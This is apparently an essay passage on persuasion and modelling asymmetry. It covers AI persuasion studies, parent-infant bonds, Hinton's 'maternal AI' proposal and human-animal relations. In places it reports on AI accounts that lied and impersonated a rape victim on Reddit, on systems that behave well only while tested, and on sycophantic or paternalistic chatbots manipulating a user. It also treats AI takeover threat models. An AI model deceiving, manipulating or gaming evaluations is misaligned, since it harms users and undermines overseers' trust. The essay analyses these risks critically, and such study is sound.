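*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if AI were as persuasive in practice as it is in experiments, someone would have noticed by now. Tadepalli looks at the American midterm elections of November 2026, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this and lost badly, and the polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign used chatbots to canvass voters by text message, and only 1.7% of those contacted replied. He also points to the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject, none of which had reached a real audience. Many such operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

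The election result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. Many of the advertisements were also crude. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*, some showed scenes too absurd to believe, and voters may have found them manipulative. These AI-made videos were sent to everyone, without any conversation or model of the viewer, so their failure is little evidence of what a chatbot could do. Experts also told CNA that some foreign interference may not have been discovered yet.

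The low reply rate is more informative, because the chatbots were doing roughly what they do well in experiments. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is the hard part of persuasion. Study participants have agreed to pay attention, unlike voters who receive a text message from a stranger. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That is a useful saving for a campaign, but not a dramatic one.

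One covert experiment did have a strong effect in a real setting. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world*, reports that the accounts did better than about 98% of human users. They also lied freely, and one posed as a rape victim. Linch considers the experiment unethical but thinks this may make it more realistic, since people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion won't follow research ethics either. But the forum's users had asked for arguments, which makes it less realistic. Considering all the evidence, Linch guesses that AI's overall persuasive ability is between that of an average person and an average professional.

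Considering who starts the conversation resolves much of this disagreement. A political campaign has to interrupt people, and AI hasn't made that much easier. A chatbot that people already consult doesn't have to. Neither does a platform that controls what its users see and which of their actions it rewards, as the program did in Dezfouli's game. Tadepalli deliberately leaves that kind of influence out of his argument. It is also where predicting users' behavior with a model has most clearly proved useful, though so far only in simple tasks.

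### Long relationships with systems that remember

The largest gap in the evidence concerns people who use the same chatbot for months or years. Almost all the experiments paired strangers for a single conversation, or for a few on different subjects. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is an open question whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound effects that would otherwise fade. If 40% of an effect survived each month, and a new conversation each month added 10 points, the total would level off at about 17 points. Nobody knows whether later conversations would work as well as the first, and people might get tired of the subject.

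A chatbot with a long memory would also know much more about its user. The personal information in the 2025 study was an opinion, a short explanation and a few demographic details. Park and colleagues learned far more from their two-hour interviews, so the figure of 0.43 points is weak evidence of how much a detailed model could add. It might still add little, if general arguments already achieve most of the persuasion possible in a long conversation. Or it might matter most in situations that experiments leave out, for example if the chatbot knows that the tenant gives in late at night or after a quarrel with her sister.

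A user's relationship with a chatbot may matter more than the information it has about them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages can be unusually effective when they come from someone the recipient already knows, and a chatbot that has given a user good advice for a year is familiar to them. Kalla's participants used a chatbot for eight weeks, which is long for an experiment but short compared with habitual use. However, long-term users also have more time to learn how the chatbot behaves and to notice if its advice always seems to lead to the same paid service.

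There is also no full equivalent in conversation of Dezfouli's procedure, in which a system learns from one person's reactions as it goes and plans many steps ahead. The reward model came closest, but it predicted only the effect of the next reply and learned from other people's conversations. A stronger version would need a great many conversations and a record of what each person did afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped run the 2026 study, withholds most of its transcripts partly because people could use them to train more persuasive models. A company that runs both a chatbot and a shop would collect the same kind of data through its normal business, and could measure what worked by purchases instead of survey answers.

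## What does the bond between parent and infant show?

A company that talks to the same people for years could learn a lot about how to steer them, but a long relationship in which one side models the other much better doesn't have to harm the weaker side. Nearly everyone starts life in such a relationship. A parent learns when her baby will get hungry, what will distract him in the bath and how he will react to a stranger, while he knows almost nothing comparable about her. In most families she uses what she knows for his benefit. The bond between parent and infant is therefore the best argument that a modelling asymmetry can be benign, and several people have proposed it as a pattern for living with advanced AI.

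### Attunement

In *attunement*, a caregiver matches and responds to an infant's changing emotional state. The psychiatrist Daniel Stern gave the best-known account of it in *The Interpersonal World of the Infant* (1985). In one of his examples, a nine-month-old boy bangs on a soft toy in a steady rhythm. His mother joins in with "kaaaa-bam", stretching the first syllable while his arm is in the air and saying the second as he hits the toy. She uses her voice to match the timing and force of his movement, and so the feeling behind it, rather than copying the movement itself.

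Stern used the term *vitality affects* for feelings that show in how someone moves, such as surging, fading or bouncing. *A glimpse into social perception in light of vitality forms* quotes his comparison with puppets, which can hardly change their faces but still look lethargic or jaunty from the way they move. A parent can read a baby's feelings in the same way, long before the baby has words for them.

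Stern also asked mothers to get the match slightly wrong, to see whether their infants would notice. One mother usually jiggled her baby in time with his excitement as he played. When she jiggled him more slowly than his mood called for, he stopped and looked round at her. He could tell that something had changed without knowing why. Most of the skill in attunement is the parent's, since she has to read the baby's state and choose a response that fits it.

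### The still-face experiment

The psychologist Edward Tronick and his colleagues had already tried a much larger disruption in the *still-face experiment*, which they first presented in 1975, according to The Gottman Institute. A mother plays with her baby, stops responding to him, and then starts playing again. In the standard version, each stage lasts two minutes.

*From Early Micro-Temporal Interaction Patterns to Child Cortisol Levels* (Müller, Zietlow and colleagues, 2022) describes a still-face experiment with infants aged three to eight months. Each baby sat in a booster seat, with no toys or pacifier. At a signal, the mother turned her head away and silently counted to ten. She then turned back and looked slightly above the baby's head, without speaking, gesturing or changing her expression.

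In Tronick's original description, the infant "rapidly sobers and grows wary". He tries repeatedly to get a response, and when nothing works he turns away and withdraws. *Video-feedback intervention for promoting social engagement in children with neurodevelopmental disabilities* explains that when the mother starts playing again, infants typically look at her and smile more.

These are averages, and many infants respond differently. In a smartphone-adapted version of the experiment, *The association of maternal-infant interactive behavior, dyadic frontal alpha asymmetry, and maternal anxiety* found the usual drop in positive emotion in 68% of infants and the usual rise in negative emotion in only 53%. Culture seems to matter too. In *Cultural Variation in Emotional Reactivity and Regulation in Infants From Uganda and the UK*, British infants looked at their mothers more than Ugandan infants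 did, during play and when the mother's face was still.

The experiment is good evidence that infants expect a response from their mothers and care about getting one. It doesn't show that they know anything about her reasons. A baby who has learned only that his mother usually smiles back would also be upset when she stopped.

### Mismatch and repair

Tronick explains these reactions with his *mutual regulation model*. In the review *A two-person neuroscience perspective on parent-infant dyadic expansion of consciousness*, Procissi, Capelli and colleagues, including Tronick (2026), compare parent and infant to a dancing couple whose steps fit together without perfect choreography. A young infant can calm himself only a little. He signals his state with his face, voice and posture. His caregiver's response changes that state, and he signals again. The two are in a *match* when they share an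 emotional state, such as happy engagement, and in a *mismatch* when they don't. *Repair* is the return to a match.

Mismatches are very common even in ordinary pairs. The paediatrician Claudia Gold, who wrote a book with Tronick, said in an interview for the website Dr. Beurkens that about 70% of interactions are mismatched, and that Tronick at first took this for a mistake in his data. The figure must depend on what researchers count as a match, but *Mutual positive engagement with mother* (Abney, Sheinkopf and colleagues, 2026), a study of 974 mothers with their four-month-olds, also found that mismatch was the most common state. During play, the mother was most often cheerful while the baby was neutral. These were at-risk families, so the proportions may differ in others.

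Mothers were also the first to look happy in 95% of the happy matches during play. This is weak evidence that infants were responding to their mothers, because a mother who smiles for most of the session will nearly always be first, whoever is responding to whom.

Repair seems to matter more than constant matching because it gives the infant practice in recovering from small upsets. An infant whose mother never misread him would not learn that a bad moment can pass or that his own signals can help end it. Müller and colleagues tested part of this idea by timing how long 58 pairs, including 22 in which the mother had an anxiety disorder, took to reach a happy match after the still-face stage. When the children were between one and two years old, a standard test classified their attachment as secure or insecure based on how they behaved when a parent left the room and came back. Pairs whose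 children were classified as insecure had taken longer to repair and had been 48% less likely to achieve a repair.

An earlier study that Müller and colleagues cite found that moderate coordination between mother and infant predicted secure attachment, while low and high coordination both predicted insecure attachment. A mother who tracks every change in her baby's mood may be doing so because she is anxious, or may leave the baby nothing to work out alone. None of these studies changed how mothers behaved and then followed the children, so the link between repair and attachment may have other causes, such as temperament. An anxiety disorder in the mother also predicted a more than fivefold higher risk of insecure attachment.

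If Tronick is right, parent and infant achieve only part of mutual understanding. Each can predict the other a little, and together they correct misreadings throughout the day, though the infant grasps none of the parent's reasons. This suggests judging AI mainly by whether it corrects its misreadings, which is more realistic than expecting it never to misread anyone. Suppose the tenant writes that she can't face a hearing, and her chatbot wrongly concludes that she wants to settle. By this standard, it should change course when she objects. But repair in infancy depends on a parent who wants to get it right, and a chatbot built to secure a settlement could use her objection to choose its next argument.

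### What infants can infer about care

Thomas, Steele and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Do Infants Experience Caregiving?* that people can receive care without understanding it, just as they breathed oxygen for most of history without knowing what it was. An infant might know only that screaming tends to bring a face and then relief. At the other extreme, he might see care as an adult observer does, as a lasting relationship in which a more capable person uses her abilities to help a less capable one.

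The essay, whose authors include the psychologists Alison Gopnik and Rebecca Saxe, argues that infants are closer to the adult view than most people think. It proposes that infants have an *intuitive theory* of care, an everyday framework for explaining and predicting what people do, in which care is intimate, altruistic and unequal. Dominance is also unequal, but the weaker party gives up its goals for those of the stronger, whereas in care the stronger party works for the weaker party's goals.

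Infants can't describe their expectations, so researchers measure where they look and for how long, assuming they look longer at events that surprise them. By five months, infants look longer when a person who has repeatedly reached for a ball reaches for a teddy bear instead. They seem to see the reaching as aimed at the ball, rather than as a movement to the left or right.

In one experiment on care, infants of eight to ten months watched a puppet share an orange slice with one woman and pass a ball back and forth with another. The puppet then stood between the two women and began to cry. In preliminary results, the infants looked first at the woman who had shared the orange, as if they expected her to help. When a new puppet cried instead, they showed no such expectation. The infants therefore seemed to connect the woman with that particular puppet, rather than just picking out the kinder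 woman.

Another experiment tested what infants expect of unequal individuals. A small cartoon character danced with a large one and another small one, touching both, and then showed distress. Infants looked first and longest at the large character. They did not show this pattern when the characters danced without touching, or when the character in distress was large. Infants apparently expect big individuals to comfort small ones, but only when the two are close.

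An infant's glance at a cartoon is indirect evidence for something as complex as a theory of altruism. Nearly all the infants were also American, Canadian or European, and Thomas and colleagues accept that the findings may not be universal. Even if their interpretation is right, the infant's theory is about a type of relationship. He can use it to predict who is likely to come when he cries, but he can learn very little from it about what his caregiver believes, why she sometimes takes longer, or what she is planning for next week.

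### Steering a parent without understanding her

An infant can nevertheless influence his parent with some skill. In *Infants Time Their Smiles to Make Their Moms Smile*, Ruvolo, Messinger and Movellan (2015) analysed weekly recordings of 13 pairs of mothers and infants to find out what, if anything, each partner timed their smiles to achieve. The recordings were made when the infants were between 4 and 17 weeks old.

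Their method came from robotics. For each infant, they built a model that predicted when his mother would start and stop smiling. They then calculated the best times for him to smile if he had a particular goal, such as both of them smiling. They did the same for three other goals and checked which set of times was closest to when he actually smiled. They analysed the mothers in the same way.

For 10 of the 13 mothers, the goal that best fit their behavior was smiling together with the infant. For 11 of the 13 infants, it was getting the mother to smile while not smiling themselves. An infant with this goal can't stop smiling altogether, because his mother would soon stop too. His best strategy is to smile now and then, just enough to keep her smiling, and this is roughly what the infants did.

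The researchers then programmed a childlike robot, Diego-San, with the infants' strategy and had it play smiling games with 32 students. With this strategy, the students spent more time smiling while the robot wasn't than they did when it copied their smiles, replayed its smiles from an earlier session or mixed the infants' strategy with copying. The students rated sessions more highly when they and the robot spent longer smiling together, so their smiling alone wasn't a sign that they enjoyed those sessions most.

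Ruvolo and colleagues use "goal" in the sense in which a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room warm, and they don't claim that infants know they have this goal. The infant has a model of his mother in the broad sense, because his timing fits her reactions, but the model needs to contain little more than how long she will keep smiling when he isn't. A robot with no childhood or feelings got the same result with the same rule.

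The rule works because the mother likes to see her baby smile, which gives him some influence over her. An adult who didn't care about babies would be much harder to influence this way. Similarly, crying gets a parent out of bed only if the baby's distress matters to her. Unlike the deceptive sender in the ultimatum game, a loving parent benefits when the weaker side does, so she has reason to use what she knows to help her baby.

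### AI as mother, child or teammate

Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, wants AI companies to reproduce this arrangement by giving their models "maternal instincts" (Fortune, 2025). He expects intelligent agents to develop the subgoals of staying alive and gaining control, whatever their other goals, and he doubts that people could dominate such agents for long. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* quotes him describing a baby's control over its mother as the only existing example of "a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent thing".

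Hinton therefore casts AI as the mother and people as the babies. In Toronto in spring 2026, he said that AI must care more about people than about itself, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother*. He called the idea "the best I can do here, so far".

A baby influences his mother, but "controls" is too strong a word. His crying can determine when she comes, but she decides whether to feed him, give him medicine or leave him alone for a while. If she thinks something is bad for him, she may refuse it however much he cries. A maternal AI might likewise respond to everything people told it and still make all the important decisions.

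In October 2026, at a science festival in Tenerife, Hinton also addressed the worry that an AI system able to rewrite its own code might delete its concern for people. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre que cuida de su bebé indefenso?* (2026) reports that he compared such a system to a mother whose baby is crying at night. She may wish she could sleep, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that gets her up, because she knows her baby would suffer. Hinton argued that an AI that cared about people would likewise want to go on caring.

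This is a good argument, since anyone deciding whether to change their motives has to judge the change by the motives they have now. But the same reasoning would also lead a system with bad motives to keep them. The argument also holds only if the system can tell which changes would weaken its concern. A parent who takes a demanding job may end up caring less about her children without ever choosing to.

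Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, gives AI a different role. His company, Softmax, works on what he calls *organic alignment*. *Alignment* usually means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users want. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*, Shear describes it as a process that never finishes, like how family members keep adjusting to one another. He compares building AI to raising a child who cares about others, and thinks that a child who only follows rules will grow up dangerous. The AI would eventually become a good teammate and citizen. Shear also uses the example of the crying baby, but from the other side. He controls his son, but his son can get him up in the middle of the night, so he calls the relationship "hierarchical, but two-way".

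Softmax trains AI agents in simulations where they have to cooperate, compete, and form and leave teams, so that they develop a better theory of mind. Shear argues that today's systems often go wrong because they misjudge what people mean. He may be right, but a better theory of mind would also make a system better at manipulation. Shear treats care as something separate and deeper, which is how much different states of the world matter to an agent. So a plan for raising a caring AI has to explain where that care comes from, as well as how the AI learns to read people.

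Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, who debated Shear, rejects the family comparison altogether. He thinks that even a very general AI can remain a tool that extends human agency, and that asking how to live alongside it is close to a category error. If he is right, the system's goals matter less than who is using it. A tenant dealing with a landlords' association's obedient chatbot, for example, would worry about the association's aims. Shear answers that extremely powerful tools are dangerous even in well-meaning hands, whereas a being that cared could refuse a harmful order.

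Writers on internet forums have used both versions of the analogy. Some cast superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a parent that should protect humanity while letting it make its own mistakes. They reverse the more familiar picture of AI as humanity's child partly because children eventually replace their parents. Others start from the experience of being a parent. One father writes that he doesn't know his sons' goals, so his own can hardly be aligned with theirs, but he wants them to do well and find their own way. He doubts that rewarding an AI for good behaviour could produce this kind of concern.

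### Where would the care come from?

Parents care for their children largely because natural selection favoured parents who did. Biologists express the basic idea as a rule, according to which a gene for helping a relative tends to spread when

r × B > C,

where B is the benefit to the relative, C is the cost to the helper, and r is how closely the two are related. For a parent and child, r is ½. An AI system shares no genes with anyone, so r is 0 and this process gives it no reason to help at all.

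One reply is that care extends well beyond shared genes. Thomas and colleagues note that human infants have an unusually wide range of caregivers, some of them unrelated, and that people also care for patients, students and pets. Adoptive parents love their children without any genetic benefit. A motive's purpose is separate from its origin, and developers could try to produce concern through training instead of evolution. Futurism objects that mothers often learn to bond with their children rather than doing so by instinct, but this may help Hinton's case, because training might imitate a learned bond.

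But an adoptive parent still has a human brain, which evolved to form attachments. Nobody knows how to give an AI system the equivalent. Hinton said in 2025 that he didn't know how to do it technically, Entrepreneur reported. More than a year later, IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) still described his proposal as theoretical and without a reliable method.

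Evolution also favoured parents who actually cared, because a parent who only appeared to care would have left fewer surviving children, however convincing she was. Developers have no equivalent check and mostly judge an AI system by its behaviour during testing, which rewards the appearance of care as much as care itself. Hinton describes a related "Volkswagen effect", named after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests, in which a system that recognises a test may behave well only until the test is over.

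### Conflict and abuse

Even evolved care has limits. In 1974 the biologist Robert Trivers argued that parents and offspring should disagree about how much care each child gets. A mother is equally related to all her children, but each child is twice as related to himself as to a full sibling. Let B be the benefit to one child of more care, and C the resulting loss to his present or future siblings. The mother does best to provide the care as long as B > C, while the child does best to demand it as long as B > C/2.

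Suppose another month of breastfeeding benefits a baby by 3 units and harms his mother's later children by 4. She should wean him, because the harm is greater than the benefit. He counts the harm to his siblings at half, or 2, so he should resist. Since he is too small to win by force, Trivers expected him to use psychological tactics, such as acting younger or needier than he is. In this respect, the one who understands the other less may be the one who manipulates.

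A maternal AI would have the same problem on a larger scale, since it would have billions of children who want incompatible things. Caring deeply about both the tenant and her landlord wouldn't settle who gets the deposit. The AI would also have to deal with people who exaggerate their distress to get more than their share. A mother and baby's genetic stake in each other helps limit the conflict between them, whereas an AI's concern would have only the limits that its training gave it.

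Some parents neglect or abuse their children, and an infant's signals can make this worse. According to *The Relevance of Infant Outcome Measures*, prolonged crying is the most common trigger of abusive head trauma (shaken baby syndrome). An infant cannot tell in advance whether crying will bring care or provoke an exhausted parent.

Defenders of the analogy can reply that grandparents, neighbours, doctors and courts can step in when parents fail. Hinton similarly expects caring AI systems to protect people from rogue ones. This could work if the systems really differed from one another. But parents fail one household at a time, while a company may run copies of one model for hundreds of millions of people. If that model's concern for people were flawed, all its copies would have the flaw, and the systems meant to restrain them might come from the same training.

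### People who will not grow up

Parents give up most of their power as their children become adults, and a child can eventually judge how well his parents treated him. But people might never catch up with a superintelligent AI. Hinton seems to accept this. One of his slides in Toronto had the AI wanting people "to realize their full but rather limited potential".

However, care can work without any prospect of equality. Adults look after parents with dementia and children with severe disabilities who will always depend on them. Thomas and colleagues describe caregivers who help an elderly parent or a friend pursue a goal the caregivers think unwise, because they value that person's autonomy. An AI could in principle care in this way, leaving decisions to people even when it could predict that they would regret some of them. But human caregivers answer to other people of roughly their own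 ability, who can notice when a dependent person is losing weight or losing money. An AI far more capable than any human would have no such peers except other AI systems.

Under the analogy, the system would also have a parent's authority, even though it would be dealing with adults. A sceptical column on TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes Hinton's remark that an assistant is someone you can fire, whereas "you can't fire your mother". He sees this as an advantage because it would stop people from switching off their protection, but it is also a reason for adults to object. Suppose a maternal chatbot decides that a hearing would exhaust the tenant. It could tell her so and let her choose, or it could dwell on everything that might go wrong until she settled, sincerely believing that settling was best for her. In the second case it would be manipulating her, even though it had no motive to act against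 her interests. Real concern for the tenant would have to include concern that she make up her own mind.

### What keeps an infant safe

The bond between parent and infant shows that the weaker side can be safe despite a very large gap in how well each side understands the other, and that it can receive good care without understanding that care. The weaker side can also have real influence over the stronger one through a few simple signals. But an infant receives his parent's care because evolution shaped her motives before he was born and because other adults watch over them both, not because he understands her. Even his trust, which the philosopher Annette Baier took as a basic case of trust, doesn't make her reliable.

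People hoping for a maternal AI would have to create the parent's motives themselves, check that those motives were real and arrange for someone to step in if they failed. A baby has to do none of this. These tasks take understanding, and people would need most of it before the system became much more capable than they are. Hinton said in Tenerife that he doesn't think there is much time left to intervene while people still understand these systems.

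People also can't assume that a more intelligent being will care about them. In the same talk, Hinton noted that humans consider themselves smarter than chickens and conclude that chickens don't deserve rights.

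## What do relations between humans and animals show?

Farmers know a great deal about their hens, while the hens know almost nothing about them. For example, farmers know that hens lay more eggs when the days are long, so many light their henhouses on winter evenings to keep the hens laying. Apart from children, animals are the only minds that people have lived with for long across a large gap in ability. Writers on AI often draw a gloomy lesson from these relations, either that the cleverer species exploits the other or that the two can't understand each other.

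### The gorilla problem

The best-known version of the first claim comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The human lineage split from that of gorillas about ten million years ago, and gorillas now survive only as far as people let them. According to the Cato Institute's review of his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell's *gorilla problem* is whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines much more intelligent than they are. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues that people's intelligence gives them power over other species, and that they are going to build systems more intelligent than themselves. They will therefore have to keep power, forever, over entities more powerful than they are. He defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do.

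This argument is about unequal capability and has little to do with unequal understanding. People have harmed gorillas mostly by clearing forests, hunting for meat and spreading disease, none of which requires much understanding of gorillas. A farmer who wants a field doesn't need to know what the gorillas want. If AI systems came to treat people this way, they could do harm even if they understood people poorly. Many of the people who know gorillas best are trying to save them, and mountain gorillas have recovered somewhat under the care of rangers and vets.

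It is also unclear how much of human control over other species intelligence explains. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that people should be extremely cautious about creating agents much more intelligent than themselves. But he notes that one can debate whether intelligence is the best explanation of this control, and that the control has limits. City rats, for example, have survived centuries of attempts to get rid of them.

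### Hunting, trapping and farming

The history of rat poison is closer to the worry about manipulation. A rat that finds an unfamiliar food usually eats a little and waits. If it falls ill, it avoids that food, so a fast poison kills some rats and the survivors learn to avoid the bait. Pest controllers got around this with poisons that take days to work, by which time the rat no longer connects its illness with the bait. These poisons work because pest controllers know how rats learn, not because the rat's learning is faulty. In the same way, a player in the prisoner's dilemma can be extorted by an opponent who knows how he adapts.

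Hunters and farmers use behavioural knowledge in the same way. Trappers set snares on paths that animals already use. In *Culturally determined interspecies communication between humans and honeyguides* (2023), Spottiswoode and Wood report that Hadza hunters in Tanzania said they whistle to each other and to birds partly to "sound like birds", although nobody has tested whether this fools their prey. Cattle handlers know that a cow will usually walk forward if a person moves past its shoulder towards its tail. All of these people can rely on a model of the average animal without knowing much about the individual. Similarly, a model of the average person was enough for Li and Yin to steer a group of people by altering AI explanations.

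Knowing an animal well can also reduce its suffering without changing what happens to it. The animal scientist Temple Grandin designed curved chutes for slaughterhouses, and cattle walk through them more calmly, partly because they can't see what is at the end. The calm benefits the cattle and also makes them easier to slaughter.

People exploit many animals by predicting their behaviour, but the size of the gap in understanding doesn't determine which ones. Pigs are about as clever as dogs, at least on many tests, and people who keep either can read them well. Most pigs end up as meat, unlike most pet dogs, because people want different things from them. As in the game theory, the harm depends on what the side that understands more wants.

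### A horse and a dog that read people

The more intelligent party doesn't always model the other better. In Berlin in the early 1900s, the retired teacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse, Clever Hans, that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. A commission of experts looked for a trick in 1904 and didn't find one. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then discovered that Hans usually failed if the questioner didn't know the answer, or if Hans couldn't see the questioner. Questioners tended to bend forward slightly to watch the hoof. When the taps reached the right number, they straightened up a tiny bit, and Hans stopped tapping.

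The questioners didn't know they were signalling to the horse. In this one respect, he understood them better than they understood him, since he could tell when they expected him to stop, while they thought he was doing sums. Their greater intelligence didn't help, because it hadn't occurred to them to guard their posture. Once Pfungst knew about the signal, he played the part of the horse and worked out what numbers people were thinking of from their head movements.

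An AI system could respond to similar cues without much understanding of the person. If the tenant writes, "It probably isn't worth going to a hearing, is it?", a chatbot that has learned to give people the answers they seem to want may agree, and she may take its reply as an independent opinion. She can apply Pfungst's test here too, by asking in a way that doesn't reveal which answer she expects.

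Dogs have a more general skill at reading people than Hans, who had learned his from one man's lessons. In a common experiment, a person hides food under one of two containers and then points at or looks towards that container. Most dogs use the hint. In 2002, Brian Hare and his colleagues reported that dogs did better at this than chimpanzees and human-raised wolves. Other researchers have since questioned the comparisons because the animals were raised and tested under different conditions. But few doubt that dogs are good at following such hints. Chimpanzees are much better than dogs at many other problems, so skill at reading people can evidently develop separately from general ability.

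A dog's attention to people can also put it at a disadvantage. Dogs will sometimes follow a person's pointing to an empty container even when they could smell the food in the other one. A dog that ignored people would miss many useful hints but would be harder to mislead.

### Honeyguides

Hans and the dogs lived with people who fed them. The greater honeyguide, a small brown African bird, is wild but also works with people. It knows where wild bees nest but can't easily get at the wax it feeds on. People can smoke out the bees and chop the nest open, but often don't know where it is. The bird gets a person's attention with a chattering call and flies from tree to tree towards the nest. People take the honey and the bird eats wax from the leftover comb, so they hardly compete.

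People also call the birds. Yao honey hunters in northern Mozambique make a loud trill followed by a grunt, "brrr-hm", which they learned from their fathers. Claire Spottiswoode, Keith Begg and Colleen Begg tested this call in *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism* (2016). According to the BBC's *Wild birds 'come when called' to help hunt honey*, Spottiswoode went on 72 walks of 15 minutes with two Yao hunters, playing recordings of the honey call, of hunters shouting words such as their own names, or of a dove. The shouted words and the dove were included to check whether the birds responded to any human or any noise.

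When a recording of the honey call was played, the chance that a honeyguide would lead the party rose from about 33% to 66%, and the overall chance of finding a nest rose from 17% to 54%. Why Evolution Is True's *Honeyguides and humans* (2016) reports that the recording's loudness made no difference. The birds were responding to something specific about the call, which in effect signals that the person is looking for honey.

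Honeyguides seem to learn locally what a honey hunter's call means. Hadza hunters in Tanzania use a melodious whistle instead of the trill used in Mozambique, so Spottiswoode and Wood played both calls in both countries. The table shows how often a honeyguide came and began to guide.

| Sound played | Tanzania (Hadza area) | Mozambique (Yao area) |
|---|---|---|
| Hadza whistle | 81.5% | 25.9% |
| Yao trill and grunt | 24% | 73.1% |
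| Other human sounds | 26.1% | 50% |

The sounds carried about equally well in both places, so the birds hadn't just failed to hear the foreign call. Each side now has a reason to keep to the local convention. In an earlier study, Hadza hunters found 3.3 nests an hour with a bird's help and 0.5 without. A hunter who whistles can therefore expect about

0.81 × 3.3 + 0.19 × 0.5 ≈ 2.8

nests an hour, while one who switched to the Yao call could expect about 1.2.

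This is real communication across a very wide gap, and it takes about one word on each side. It has survived because people and birds both benefit and both soon find out if it hasn't worked. The bird isn't cooperative by nature. *How honeyguide birds talk to people* (University of Cambridge, 2016) explains that the bird lays its eggs in other birds' nests, where its chick uses a hooked beak to kill the chicks it hatches beside.

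People also take advantage of the honeyguide. A researcher quoted by WUTC (2016) saw "elements of both mutualism and manipulation" in the relationship. Brian Wood and his colleagues reported in 2014 that Hadza hunters often hide, bury or burn the leftover comb so that the bird stays hungry and guides them again. The hunters predict the bird better than it predicts them, and they use this to exploit it. There is a limit to this, because a honeyguide that never got any wax could stop guiding.

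The partners also don't have to be right about each other to cooperate. Honeyguides occasionally lead people to a snake or a large animal instead of bees. Some African cultures interpret this as punishment for failing to leave the bird its wax, while others consider it a friendly warning. *To Bees or Not to Bees* (Lloyd-Jones, Muamedi and Spottiswoode, 2025) reports that this happened on 4 of 108 guided hunts in one year, when birds led people to three snakes and a dead mammal. It wasn't more common after a bird had gone unrewarded, though four cases provide only a weak test of the punishment explanation. The best explanation seemed to be that the bird had misremembered where the bees were. If so, many hunters are wrong about the bird's motives. In *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini*, 27 of 30 hunters who had ended up at something other than bees thought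 the bird had meant to take them there.

Lloyd-Jones and colleagues point out that the false theory may even help, because people who fear punishment leave more wax. These partners can predict each other well enough for the task, but they fall short of mutual understanding because they don't grasp each other's reasons. Such prediction is enough for finding honey, but it would be a poor basis for a relationship in which one side's reasons could change without warning.

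### Why people don't trade with ants

Some people hope that a very capable AI would trade with humanity rather than destroy it. A common reply is that people don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks this reply underestimates ants, which could do many things people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, carrying glue into cracks, keeping other insects off crops and leaving the kitchen when asked. People can kill ants and take their crumbs, but they can't get most of these services by force.

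She estimates what hiring ants to clean would cost. An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a colony of a million needs about 2 kilograms, or $3 worth of sugar. She assumes the ants would want $5 to give up foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip a 1.5-kilogram carcass in about three weeks, or roughly 70 grams a day, which is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. Light cleaning by a person costs around $35 an hour. The figures are rough, and 70 grams probably understates what the ants could do, because a colony that eats 2 kilograms a day must be able to gather far more than that.

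Grace argues that people don't trade with ants because they can't tell the ants what they want or that they would give something in return. Ants may also lack the necessary concepts, or the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. AI systems can already talk to people, so the comparison fails on the most important point. She also argues that people and AI could negotiate even if an AI's thoughts were far above people's, because an offer such as "go over there and we won't kill you" uses very simple concepts and would be worth a lot to both people and ants. The honeyguides support this argument, since they show that a useful exchange requires little shared vocabulary.

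Grace concedes that people may eventually have less to offer AI than ants could offer people, because ants can do things that humans can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything that people can do. Even so, it can be worth paying someone with no skills to get out of the way.

Communication makes trade possible, but it also makes command possible. People communicate with horses well enough to give them orders, and for most of history this let them use horses as labour rather than trade with them. The honeyguide gets something closer to a trade because nobody owns it and it can fly away. The weaker party is therefore probably protected by being able to refuse and still being worth having as a partner, like the receiver who can reject an offer in the ultimatum game. People currently have that kind of power over AI, which needs their electricity, chips and business. They would lose some of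 this power with each job they could no longer do without AI.

### Treadwell and the bears

People can also imagine a relationship that isn't there. Carlsmith's essay *Gentleness and the artificial Other* describes Timothy Treadwell, an environmental activist who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska. Treadwell petted them, talked to them and said he would die for them. He refused to carry bear spray or put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003, a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend.

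A man who helped clear the site said that Treadwell had treated the bears like people in bear costumes. Werner Herzog, who made the documentary *Grizzly Man* from Treadwell's footage, saw no kinship in the bears' faces, only a "half-bored interest in food". Carlsmith compares Treadwell's mistake to that of a woman he knew who loved a man so much that it took her a while to see that he didn't love her back.

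Treadwell must have predicted bears fairly well to live so close to them for so long, but he took this success as a sign of a bond. It wasn't even good evidence that he was safe. If the chance of a fatal attack had been 5% each summer, he would still have had about a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of getting through the first twelve unharmed. A long run of good behaviour is weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen, and this also applies to a chatbot that has been helpful every day for a year.

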